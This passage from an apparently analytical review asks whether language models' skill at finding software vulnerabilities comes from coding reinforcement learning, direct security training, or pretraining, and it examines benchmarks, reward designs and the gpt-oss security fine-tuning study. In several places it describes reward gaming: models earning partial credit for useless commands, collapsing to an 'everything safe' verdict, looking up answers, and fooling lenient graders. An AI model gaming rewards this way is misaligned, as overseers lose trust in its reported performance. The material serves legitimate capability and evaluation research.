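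The biggest limitation is that SWE-agent-LM learned by imitation and was never rewarded when its own attempts passed tests. Imitating a narrow set of sessions may also harm a model's other skills more than reinforcement learning does. In the SWE-RL experiment, the supervised model got worse on several coding benchmarks outside its training domain, while the reinforcement learning model didn't. The Cyber-Zero result is therefore good evidence that narrow imitation of bug fixing doesn't produce security skill in 2024 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about whether training with test-based rewards does.

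A second result supports the same conclusion but has a different gap. Wang and colleagues ran three 32B models on CyberGym, which uses real flaws in real projects. Other developers had tuned the models (SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B) to fix bugs in SWE-bench. None reproduced more than 2.0% of the described flaws, while the best general model in the same run, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9%. The three models worked in OpenHands, the agent framework they had been tuned for, so an unfamiliar set-up can't explain their low scores. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the models before their bug-fixing training, when they might have scored 0% or 5%, so nobody can calculate T.

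### Why vulnerability detection sets mislead

Researchers have tested many more models on a task that takes fewer resources to run, classifying a single function as vulnerable or safe. They usually build the test sets from commits (recorded changes to the code) that fix security flaws in open-source projects, counting the function as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. PrimeVul, a widely used set, has 435 of these before-and-after pairs in its test split.

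The labels "vulnerable" and "safe" can both be wrong. A commit that fixes a flaw may also rename variables or tidy up neighbouring functions, so an automatic rule can mark harmless code as vulnerable. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites an audit by Croft and colleagues that found 20 to 71% of labels inaccurate, depending on the dataset. Code isn't always safe after a fix, either. In the CyberGym experiments, the agents' inputs crashed programs that the maintainers had supposedly repaired, and Wang and colleagues traced 18 of these cases to incomplete patches in 15 projects.

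Even a correct label may depend on code the model isn't given. The read_name function from earlier can read past the end of a message. But if every caller kept messages in a buffer of at least 256 bytes, it could never read past the end of that buffer, because a one-byte length can't exceed 255. The function's code doesn't show whether callers do this. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection which found that many functions in these datasets are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

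It is unclear how much models improve when they see the surrounding code. *VulAgent* (2025) reports that a system of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o judged 17.5% of PrimeVul pairs correctly without context and 28.7% with it. However, the published percentages fit totals of exactly 80 pairs without context and 355 with it, which add up to PrimeVul's 435. The two results therefore probably come from different groups of pairs, and the 355 may have been easier.

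Another problem is that most papers report F1, a score meant to reward both catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a program that labels every function in PrimeVul's balanced test set as vulnerable would get an F1 of 0.67, higher than many language models, even though it would raise a false alarm for every safe function.

Pairs expose this trick, because a model has to flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. But guessing also produces some correct pairs. Suppose a model flags any function with probability $p$, whatever the code says. Then

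$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{both wrong}) = p(1-p)$$

A coin-flipping model, with $p = 0.5$, gets 25% of pairs right. It also gets 25% backwards, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the patched one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the backwards pairs from the correct ones. This net score is zero for any model that ignores the difference between the two versions, however often it flags code as vulnerable.

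They ran 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, asking about each function three times and taking the majority verdict. The table adds two imaginary models for comparison. All figures except F1 are percentages of pairs.

| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
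| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 has the best F1 of the four real models because it flagged both versions of most pairs. Across seven commercial and large open models on six datasets, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and barely correlated with the share it got right (0.16). For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models' default answers also vary a good deal. *TREAT* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B cleared both versions in about 80% of PrimeVul pairs.

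The models may still register the patch despite these low scores. For six open models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to pick the vulnerable version of each pair. The models' own verdicts ranked the two versions correctly 50 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 81% for the classifier. But patches usually add code, so the patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, and a rule based only on length would do even better than the classifier. On pairs of nearly equal length, classifiers for a larger group of models still typically got 78% right, but they fell to about 55% where the patch had removed code. So the models' internal states reflect that someone added a check, but this doesn't show that the models understand why the check matters.

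*Beyond True or False* found that, across ten models, 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on a wrong explanation, so even correct verdicts need checking. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line that formats text. The real flaw was in how the function copied an address, which the model labeled good practice.

Small differences in method can change the results as much as a change of model does. DeepSeek-R1 judged 5.5% of PrimeVul pairs correctly in *Learning to Focus* (2025), 17% in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test and 18.9% in the baseline in *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The last two figures are similar, but the net score was 14 points in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test and only 4.4 in the *VulInstruct* baseline, where the model got many more pairs backwards. Comparing a coding model's score from one paper with its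 predecessor's score from another is therefore nearly worthless.

### Reasoning models and their siblings

Cichoń and Dmitruk's test is more useful for comparing models within a single experiment. Their general-purpose models include three pairs in which the same developer released an instruct version and a reasoning version of the same size. Reinforcement learning is a common way to make reasoning models, so these pairs bear more directly on the argument than SWE-agent-LM does. The table omits a fourth pair, Foundation-Sec-8B, because its developer tuned it for security.

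| Model | Net score, instruct | Net score, reasoning | F1, instruct | F1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | −0.9 | 4.9 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The reasoning model had the higher net score in all three comparisons, but only the Olmo gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the two models' answers are treated as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance in about two of every thousand experiments. The other two gaps could easily be due to chance. Phi-4-mini's 18-point rise in F1 is a misleading sign of improvement, because the reasoning model flagged 92% of functions, compared with 45% for the instruct model, but was hardly better at telling the two versions of a function apart.

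These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cichoń and Dmitruk don't describe how the developers trained the models, so the reasoning versions may have practised mostly mathematics, and the instruct versions may also have had some reinforcement learning. The reasoning versions of Olmo and Phi also wrote out their reasoning before almost every answer, so the extra tokens alone might explain Olmo's gain. The Ministral reasoning model completed no recognisable block of reasoning and gained almost nothing. That fits the idea that reasoning at answer time produced Olmo's gain, although it's a single case.

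The gap is larger between Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored −1.7, and the finished Qwen3-8B, which scored 12.2 when Cichoń and Dmitruk ran it on their own hardware. The difference is far beyond chance and shows that post-training as a whole can matter a great deal. But the base model had never learned to follow instructions, and it answered without the long reasoning that the finished model wrote every time. The two models therefore differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what raised the score.

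DeepSeek's models allow a comparison at much larger scale. DeepSeek made R1 by reinforcement learning on the base model behind V3, so V3 would be the natural comparison. Cichoń and Dmitruk instead tested V3.2, a later model. Over six datasets, R1 had an average net score of 9.3 and V3.2 had 3.8. Nearly all of this lead comes from PrimeVul and from their own pooled set, which draws over 40% of its pairs from PrimeVul. On the other four datasets, R1 averages about 7 and V3.2 about 6.

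*From SFT to RL* (2026) found no advantage for R1. A second language model checked whether each explanation identified the real flaw, so a lucky guess didn't count. An updated version of R1 got 21.6% of pairs right, against 22.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and got more pairs backwards (5.6% against 2.0%). The result shows that being a reasoning model isn't enough to produce a visible lead on this kind of test. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless, because V3.1 is a newer model and its training may well have included it.

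Models that specialise in code don't stand out either. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a lower net score than the small general-purpose Qwen3-8B, both on the pooled set and on average over the six datasets. On the capture-the-flag benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues used, it solved 24.5% of tasks, barely more than the older Qwen2.5 32B model's 23.2%. The models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of coding practice. Still, if ordinary coding practice transferred strongly to security at every scale, dedicated coding models would probably do better.

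### Small models and the frontier

Developers of the most capable models report a different result. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos Preview's security skill as a by-product of general improvements. Both observations could be accurate, because frontier models differ from small ones in ways that affect transfer.

One possible reason is that finding a flaw takes several skills at once. Suppose an agent has to navigate a project, trace a path to the flaw and build an input that triggers it, and that each step succeeds or fails independently. The chances then multiply. Imagine that coding practice raises a model's chance of tracing the path correctly from 50% to 70%:

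| Imaginary model | Chance of each of the other two steps | Overall success before | Overall success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Strong | 80% | 32.0% | 44.8% |

On 300 tasks, the weak model would go from about 6 successes to 8, a difference too small to distinguish from luck, while the strong model would go from 96 to 134. The same gain in tracing would look like no transfer in the weak model and a large improvement in the strong one. These numbers are only an illustration, but the problem is serious for real agents on CyberGym, where none of the three bug-fixing models scored above 2.0%.

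Breadth of training probably matters as well. A model that only imitates bug-fixing sessions can forget how to do anything else, as SWE-agent-LM-7B seems to have done. Developers of general models mix coding with mathematics, tool use and instruction following, so the model keeps practicing abilities that security tasks also require. Varied coding tasks could help too, because a model that has debugged C programs, read crash reports and worked in a terminal has less to learn than one that has mostly edited Python.

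But breadth also weakens the frontier reports as evidence of transfer, because the more varied a company's coding tasks are, the more likely some of them involve security. JetBrains included security hardening among its tasks, and a model that practises adding missing bounds checks is doing something very close to finding them. Without a list of the training tasks, an outsider can't tell whether a model's security skill carried over from ordinary coding or came from practising security tasks directly.

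The poor results on function-level tests are weak evidence against the frontier reports, because those tests barely separate strong models from weak ones. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, had a net score of 20.5 on the 1,000 pairs, higher than Claude Opus 4.8's 15.8. Even models tuned for security scored no higher than about 5. If a test doesn't detect the effect of training aimed directly at security, it could easily miss a side effect of training on ordinary coding.

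Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for large, broadly trained models than for small, specialised ones, but the evidence for it in frontier models is mostly the developers' own claims. A developer that saves copies of its model during training could check it fairly cheaply by starting from the copy saved just before coding practice, repeating that practice without the security tasks, and comparing the model before and after on CyberGym's hardest setting, which gives the agent a codebase and no description of the flaw. Repeating the training would be the expensive part, since Wang and colleagues put the cost of running a leading model on all 1,507 flaws at about $3,000 without extended thinking.

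## Direct training on bug-finding and security tasks as a rival explanation

Developers can also train a model to find flaws directly, by giving it vulnerable code or security exercises and rewarding it for success. If they did this with the models that began finding real vulnerabilities, there is no need to assume that those models learned to trace execution by passing tests. Direct training is the simpler explanation because it doesn't rely on transfer from ordinary coding, and models usually get better at what they practise.

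Adding security practice to a model that has already had a lot of general training would help distinguish the two accounts. If the skill comes from security practice, the model should get a good deal better, at least when it has had no such practice before, whereas it should change little if general training supplied most of the skill.

### What developers have disclosed

JetBrains said that it trained a model on security. Anthropic said that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which is a partial denial. Other developers may not mention the subject.

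OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as a model anyone could download and modify. In OpenAI's account of the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that it had "extensive RL training on broad coverage data" before release. This account, too, leaves open whether the training data included security exercises.

The same paper shows that OpenAI was able to train a model on security tasks. Wallace's team built a training set of 264 capture-the-flag tasks and used the company's reinforcement learning system for reasoning models to train a security version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI did not release. OpenAI had used exercises from the same collection to evaluate o3. Developers normally keep their tests out of the training data, which is some reason to think OpenAI hadn't trained o3 on those exercises, but it could have trained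 it on others.

### How to reward finding a flaw

Rewarding a model for finding flaws is harder than rewarding it for passing tests, because somebody has to know where the flaws are. Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, reviewed 21 studies, most of them about using small specialised programs to steer fuzzers. Only three dealt with detecting vulnerabilities directly. They conclude that reinforcement learning "reshapes rather than eliminates the labeling problem", since the reward usually comes from labelled code or from a tool that detects crashes.

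The simplest reward compares the model's verdict, vulnerable or safe, with a label. It is also the easiest to earn by luck, since a random guess is right half the time. A model would get the full reward for calling read_name vulnerable because it thinks the output buffer is too small, even though the buffer is large enough and the function is vulnerable for another reason.

Models often label a function correctly as vulnerable without finding the actual flaw. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,527 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly called a function vulnerable. The shares it reports imply that the model identified the right cause in only about 34% of them. A reward based on the label alone would therefore have rewarded nearly two wrong explanations for every right one. Requiring the right type of weakness from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, would have excluded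 most of the answers with wrong explanations, but also about 270 that explained the flaw correctly and gave a different type.

A second language model can grade the explanation instead, using the published description of the flaw and the developer's patch as its answer key. The main risk is then that the grader makes mistakes. In 400 answers that Li's team checked by hand, GPT-4.1 mini made 59 grading mistakes, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B made one. GPT-4.1 mini mostly erred by accepting explanations that used the right keywords but got the cause wrong.

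Grading can also do without a judge if the model has to cite its evidence in a form that a program can compare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, turn each project into a code property graph, a network that records which functions call each other and how values flow between statements. Every element of the graph has a number. The model looks things up in the graph and lists the numbers of the elements that support its verdict. The reward depends on the overlap with a reference list:

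$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's citations that are on the reference list, and $R$ is the share of the reference list that the model cited. If the list has four elements and the model cites five, including three of the four, then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.75 and the score is about 0.67. Citing indiscriminately lowers $P$, so it is not a good way to raise the score.

The comparison is exact, but the reference list contains the evidence that the teacher, another language model called Claude Opus 4.7, cited when it investigated the same functions beforehand and reached a correct verdict. "Verified" here means that the student agreed with the teacher about the evidence. The student would score badly for citing different but equally good evidence, and it would learn to repeat any irrelevant citations the teacher habitually made.

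Running the program gives a more reliable check. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) train on CyberGym, where an input that crashes the program earns the reward only if it doesn't also crash the repaired version. This rule keeps a model from being rewarded for an unrelated crash, and Du's team noticed that capable models tended to return to the same one. However, the rule only works for flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. Rewarding crashes also misses flaws that don't cause them, such as a missing permission check.

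Capture-the-flag tasks avoid most of these problems, because the string the model submits either matches the hidden one or doesn't. The model can still cheat, most obviously by looking up the answer. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser, so they blocked every site they could find that held solutions to the exercises. Success is also rare, so the model often has no successful attempts to learn from.

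One remedy is to reward partial progress. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.0 for the flag, 0.1 for each command that runs successfully, and a penalty of 0.1 for each command that fails. Ten successful commands therefore earn as much as the flag, even if they do nothing to help find it. If an exercise allows enough turns, a model could earn more by running such commands than by solving the exercise quickly. Partial credit therefore needs careful design, though the reward values alone don't show whether Kong's model behaved this way.

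Developers can also make their own labels by planting errors. OpenAI did this for biology in the gpt-oss study, where o3 inserted mistakes into laboratory protocols and gpt-oss learned to spot them. The same method works for code, but a model may learn what planted bugs look like and miss the ones people make by accident.

### Paying for the verdict or for the reasons

*VULPO* and *Graph Is the Verifier* each trained a small open model to judge real C and C++ functions and compared a reward for the verdict alone with a richer reward. Both report the share of before-and-after pairs that the model judged correctly.

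For VULPO, Li's team started from Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. They gave it each function with its surrounding code, including functions up to two calls away. They first trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 analyses that a judge had approved, then applied reinforcement learning with eight attempts per function. A correct verdict added 0.4 to the reward, and a wrong one subtracted 0.4. The judge added up to 0.2 for pointing to the right code and up to 0.4 for explaining the cause. The team scaled these rewards up for vulnerable functions, because it is easier to be right by calling code safe. The test set of 1,970 functions came from patches newer than those in the training data.

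The other system, VulAgentRL, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and learned to query the graph before answering. Its reward gave 0.6 for the verdict, up to 0.2 for the evidence and up to 0.2 for the type of weakness. Its dataset was much smaller, with 1,122 functions from 275 projects, about a tenth of them reserved for testing. No project appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Stage | VULPO, pairs right | VulAgentRL, pairs right |
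|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| After imitating a stronger model | 15.0% | 26.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, verdict only | Below 15.0% | 27.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, full reward | 22.6% | 37.8% |

The columns come from different tests, so only the changes within each column mean much. Rewarding the verdict alone was nearly useless in both experiments, and VULPO's model finished worse than it started. When the reward required the exact type of weakness, the model learned to label every function safe, presumably because that was reliably right for the patched half and naming the right type for the other half was hard.

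In VulAgentRL, the verdict-only reward added 1.3 points, or one or two functions in the small test set. The model erred the other way, calling both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. Reinforcement learning added 11.4 points in total, of which 8.9 came with the reward for evidence.

This isn't strong evidence against test-based rewards, even though they also check only the outcome. A model can earn the reward for a yes-or-no verdict about half the time by guessing, but hardly any program passes a test suite by accident. A passing test is therefore better evidence about the reasoning behind it than a correct verdict is.

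The gains look real, with some qualifications. Li's team rescored VULPO's answers with a judge from another developer and got almost the same result, 22.3%. VULPO's model also got more pairs backwards, 6.2% compared with 3.8% before. Its net score still rose from about 4 to 16 after subtracting those pairs, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do. On functions from entirely new projects, VulAgentRL rose from 9.3% before training to 30.2% after, but reinforcement learning contributed 5.4 points instead of 11.4.

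The evidence that these small models beat much larger ones is weaker. VULPO scored 22.6%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1's 22.5%. VulAgentRL beat Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 27.3%, but Opus saw only the function itself, while the small model could look up the rest of the project. The VulAgentRL team estimates that 72% of vulnerable functions can't be judged correctly without evidence from outside the function.

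One of VULPO's results supports part of the general-coding account. Relative to other models, the trained model was strongest on memory used after it was freed, memory freed twice, and race conditions. To find these bugs, a model has to follow an object through several functions or keep track of two threads, as o3 did with the logoff bug. So rewarding correct explanations seems to have improved something close to execution tracing. But the model learned this by training on vulnerabilities, as the rival account would predict.

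### Imitating solved security exercises

Imitation alone can also raise scores considerably. The Amazon and Monash team whose tests of bug-fixing models are described in the previous section trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to capture-the-flag tasks in two ways. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues set up 658 exercises in working containers, let two other models attempt them, and kept 486 sessions that ended with the correct flag. For Cyber-Zero, they generated 9,464 training sessions without running any exercises. One language model played the contestant, and another simulated the computer with access to a published solution.

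The percentages that the team reports correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Level | Tasks | Qwen3-32B | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| University | 192 | 9 | 20 | 26 |
| Professional | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 103 (31.9%) | 108 (33.4%) |

Training on fewer than five hundred sessions raised the number of solved tasks by nearly half, which suggests that a developer wouldn't need much security data to noticeably improve a model of this size.

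It is less clear what the model learned. Cyber-Zero's simulated computer must sometimes have produced output that no real machine would, yet the training still worked. Zhuo's team observed that the trained models were better at reading messy output and at making progress without getting stuck. Both are skills for working through long tasks in a terminal, and a model could in principle learn them from ordinary programming too.

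Security knowledge also helped, at least in producing the data. When the team gave models a published solution to a related or identical task as a hint, with the flag removed, the average number of CTF-Dojo tasks they solved rose from 168 to 217. Hints were available for under a quarter of the tasks, so their effect on those tasks was probably larger than the average effect across all tasks.

### Adding security training to a strong model

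All of these experiments began with models that were poor at security. The gpt-oss study is more informative about frontier models, because it began with a capable reasoning model and used a large company's resources to train it. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss with a computing budget of millions of dollars.

Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, on the 264 exercises. The model worked in a terminal with standard security software and reasoned at its highest effort setting. The team held back a set of professional-level exercises for the final test and used another benchmark to decide when to stop training.

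The training seemed to raise the score on the professional exercises slightly, but the new score was within the old one's confidence interval. On five simulated networks that required chaining many steps together, the trained model, the untrained version and o3 all solved nothing without hints. The team also tried training the model to imitate successful sessions by a predecessor of o3, and having it propose several next steps and choose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or raised gpt-oss to o3's level.

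OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even a version trained this way fell short of "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which the company considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

Most of the failures Wallace's team saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, or abandoned a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so the team finds it "not surprising that cyber-specific fine-tuning does not significantly improve performance".

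The way the exercises were scored may hide part of the effect. The confidence intervals are for pass@12, so the scores apparently are too. Suppose training doubled the model's success rate per attempt on an exercise from 30% to 60%. Its pass@12 would rise only from 98.6% to almost exactly 100%. A model that had become much more reliable at exercises it could already solve would therefore score nearly the same. Learning to solve exercises that were previously out of reach would clearly raise the scores, but few exercises showed such a gain.

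Du and colleagues found a clearer benefit with a different design. They left the strong model alone and trained a smaller one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to write it short plans: where to look, what kind of input to build and how to check it. The planner practised on 260 CyberGym tasks and earned rewards for intermediate milestones as well as for the final crash. On 200 other tasks, GPT-5.5 carried out the plans with these results:

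| Set-up | Tasks solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 47 of 200 |
| Eight independent attempts | 126 of 200 |
| Repeated attempts, each learning from the last | 154 of 200 |
| Up to eight such attempts, with the trained planner | 169 of 200 |

The planner accounts for the increase from 154 to 169, or 7.5 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Letting GPT-5.5 try again and learn from its failures added 107 tasks without any security training.

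Weaker models gained more from the planner. GPT-5.4 mini went from 45.0% to 60.0% and GLM-5.1 from 58.5% to 71.0%, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.5's gain was due to chance. This fits the idea that security training adds less to a model that is already good, although GPT-5.5 also had fewer unsolved tasks left and so less room to improve.

### What the size of the gain implies

The large gains in small models show that direct training works. They also count somewhat against the general-coding account, at least for models of that size. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct specifically for code, but it judged only 6.6% of VulAgentRL's pairs correctly until it practised on vulnerabilities. Part of that improvement presumably came from learning the procedure, because the model never queried the graph before this training. It also never started querying the graph when the team skipped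 the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning.

This shows that a developer could have cheaply produced a skill like that of o3 or Mythos Preview through direct training, but not that either model acquired its skill that way.

The small gain in gpt-oss is what we would expect if bug-finding skill comes from general coding training, and it is the best evidence for that account in this part of the literature. But the result would fit the rival account just as well if the "broad coverage" training had already included security tasks, because another 264 exercises would then add little. The exercises may also have been too few or too narrow to produce a larger gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the set was strong on cryptography and contained no examples of finding unknown flaws in real software, which is the skill at issue.

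Saturation is a less convincing explanation. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on these tests, so there was room to improve, and a few hundred security exercises didn't close the gap. o3's advantage might have come from a larger model, better pretraining, more reinforcement learning on general tasks, or its own security training. Only the additional general reinforcement learning would favour the general-coding account.

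Even on the favourable reading, the result supports a less specific claim than that test-checked coding tasks teach bug-finding. Wallace's team credits general agentic training, meaning practice at using tools, managing time and persisting with a plan. A model could learn these skills from tasks that don't involve following values through code. The failures the team lists are mostly failures to keep working sensibly, which would limit even a model that traced programs perfectly.

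Each account may be right about different models. A few hundred security exercises can improve a weak model a lot, but a strong model may already have gained most of the benefit from other training, and the same exercises may mainly refine it. Testing this on a strong model would require three things the gpt-oss study lacked: a base model whose earlier training tasks are public, a training set of real vulnerabilities instead of puzzles, and a score for single attempts.

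## Whether reinforcement learning adds skill or draws out what pretraining left

Premise 3 is that the gain in vulnerability discovery comes from post-training and not from security text in the pretraining data. Post-training here includes both security practice and ordinary coding practice. The opposing view is that the model picked up the skill in pretraining, and post-training only elicits it or makes it reliable.

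Since 2025, researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning skill in general or draws out skill already present from pretraining, mostly using experiments on mathematics and programming. They mainly measure pass@k, because the two sides disagree about what happens when a model without reinforcement learning gets many attempts.

### What the two accounts predict

The alternative to elicitation is acquisition, in which training gives the model a skill it lacked. To turn the two accounts into predictions, let $q_i$ be the chance that a model solves problem $i$ in one attempt. Over $N$ problems,

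$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

If training only draws out existing skill, it raises $q_i$ only on problems where $q_i$ was already above zero. The trained model then leads at k = 1, and the base model catches up as k grows. If training adds skill, $q_i$ rises from zero on some problems, and the base model never solves those problems, however many attempts it gets.

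Imagine a base model that solves 90% of problems, each with a 2% chance per attempt, and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with a 90% chance per attempt and never solves the others:

| Attempts per problem | Base model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.98^k) | Trained model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 10 | 16% | 60% |
| 55 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 89% | 60% |

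With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks thirty times better than the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly 50% more problems than the trained model. Training made the model reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve others that the base model could. The first row matters more for choosing a product, but the last row is better evidence of where the skill came from.

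A finite number of failed attempts cannot show that a model would never solve a problem. If a model fails 256 times, one can only say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1.2%. After 64 failures, the limit is 4.6%. A large training run includes hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a line of reasoning that appears once in ten thousand attempts may well occur during training, and the algorithm can then reinforce it. The same reasoning has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in an evaluation with 256 attempts. Researchers who rely on pass@k can therefore mistake elicitation of a very rare skill for acquisition of a new one.

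### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the reinforcement learning models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the models they had started from solved more when given many.

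In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 12,000 programming problems for 832 steps, earning a reward only when its program passed the tests. One version of the paper reports results on 880 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved more than the original (28.1% against 23.8%), but with 128 attempts it solved fewer (42.8% against about 50%). The original model's solve rate was still rising steeply at 128 attempts.

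Yue and colleagues also list which of problems 400 to 450 each model could solve. The original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved only one problem that the original could not, and it failed on four that the original could solve. This is close to what we would expect if training only drew out existing skill and also caused some forgetting.

Lucky guesses are less of a concern for code than for mathematics, where a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. But some wrong programs pass weak tests, and a model with 128 attempts has many chances to write one. This probably helps the original model more because its answers vary more.

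In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers followed one model through training. They trained it on 2,000 problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
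| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the last 300 training steps raised the share solved in one attempt by 3.2 points but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 4.4 points. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's answers becoming less varied, which reduces exploration.

The table also shows that elicitation can have a large effect. After 450 steps, the model solved 28.3% of new problems on the first try, but even before reinforcement learning it could solve 69.1% given enough tries. Better training could therefore more than double its first-try score without teaching it to solve any problem that was previously beyond it. Large improvements in finding bugs therefore don't prove that a model acquired the skill in post-training.

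By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They conclude that imitating a stronger model can teach a model new ways of reasoning. Many developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so it would be too broad to summarize these results as showing that post-training only draws out what the base model can already do.

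### How far the result reaches

The coding experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than the mathematics experiments are. The mathematics experiments mostly began with base models, but the coding model began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had already had some post-training. A second, stronger coding model, DeepCoder-14B, began as a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These comparisons suggest that the skill was present before this round of reinforcement learning, but they can't show that it came from pretraining.

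Some of the benchmarks also left little room for improvement. The base model in the table above solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH500, another test set, within 256 attempts. The claim that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is less well supported than the pass@k curves. It rests partly on measuring how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and the researchers measured this for 16 answers to each of two problems.

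Yue and colleagues expect that more training, better exploration, or practice over many turns in a real environment could give different results. They saw a hint of this when they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, which improved pass@128.

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, pursues the first of these possibilities, that the earlier models hadn't trained for long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that prolonged training can bring out behaviour that a base model doesn't show even when researchers sample it extensively. Length alone is unlikely to be the reason, because in the table above more steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256. A long run would also need new problems, or some way to keep the model's attempts varied. The model also makes far more attempts during a long run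 than in any evaluation, so training has more chances to find and strengthen very rare behaviour.

This objection applies most strongly to the models that found real vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably train them for much longer than 450 steps and on far more varied tasks, and an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model can't rule out that such training adds skill.

### Learning to combine known operations

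Another reply is that new skills are often combinations of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with a task that closely resembles execution tracing. They wrote 25 Python functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names like func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did. If one function reverses a word and another removes its vowels, applying them in that order to "stream" gives "maerts" and then "mrts".

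The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what each function did on its own. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for predicting the right output. They trained some copies on single functions and others on pairs. The test used functions that the model had learned individually but that had never appeared in combination during reinforcement learning.

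| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | About 30% | About 15% |

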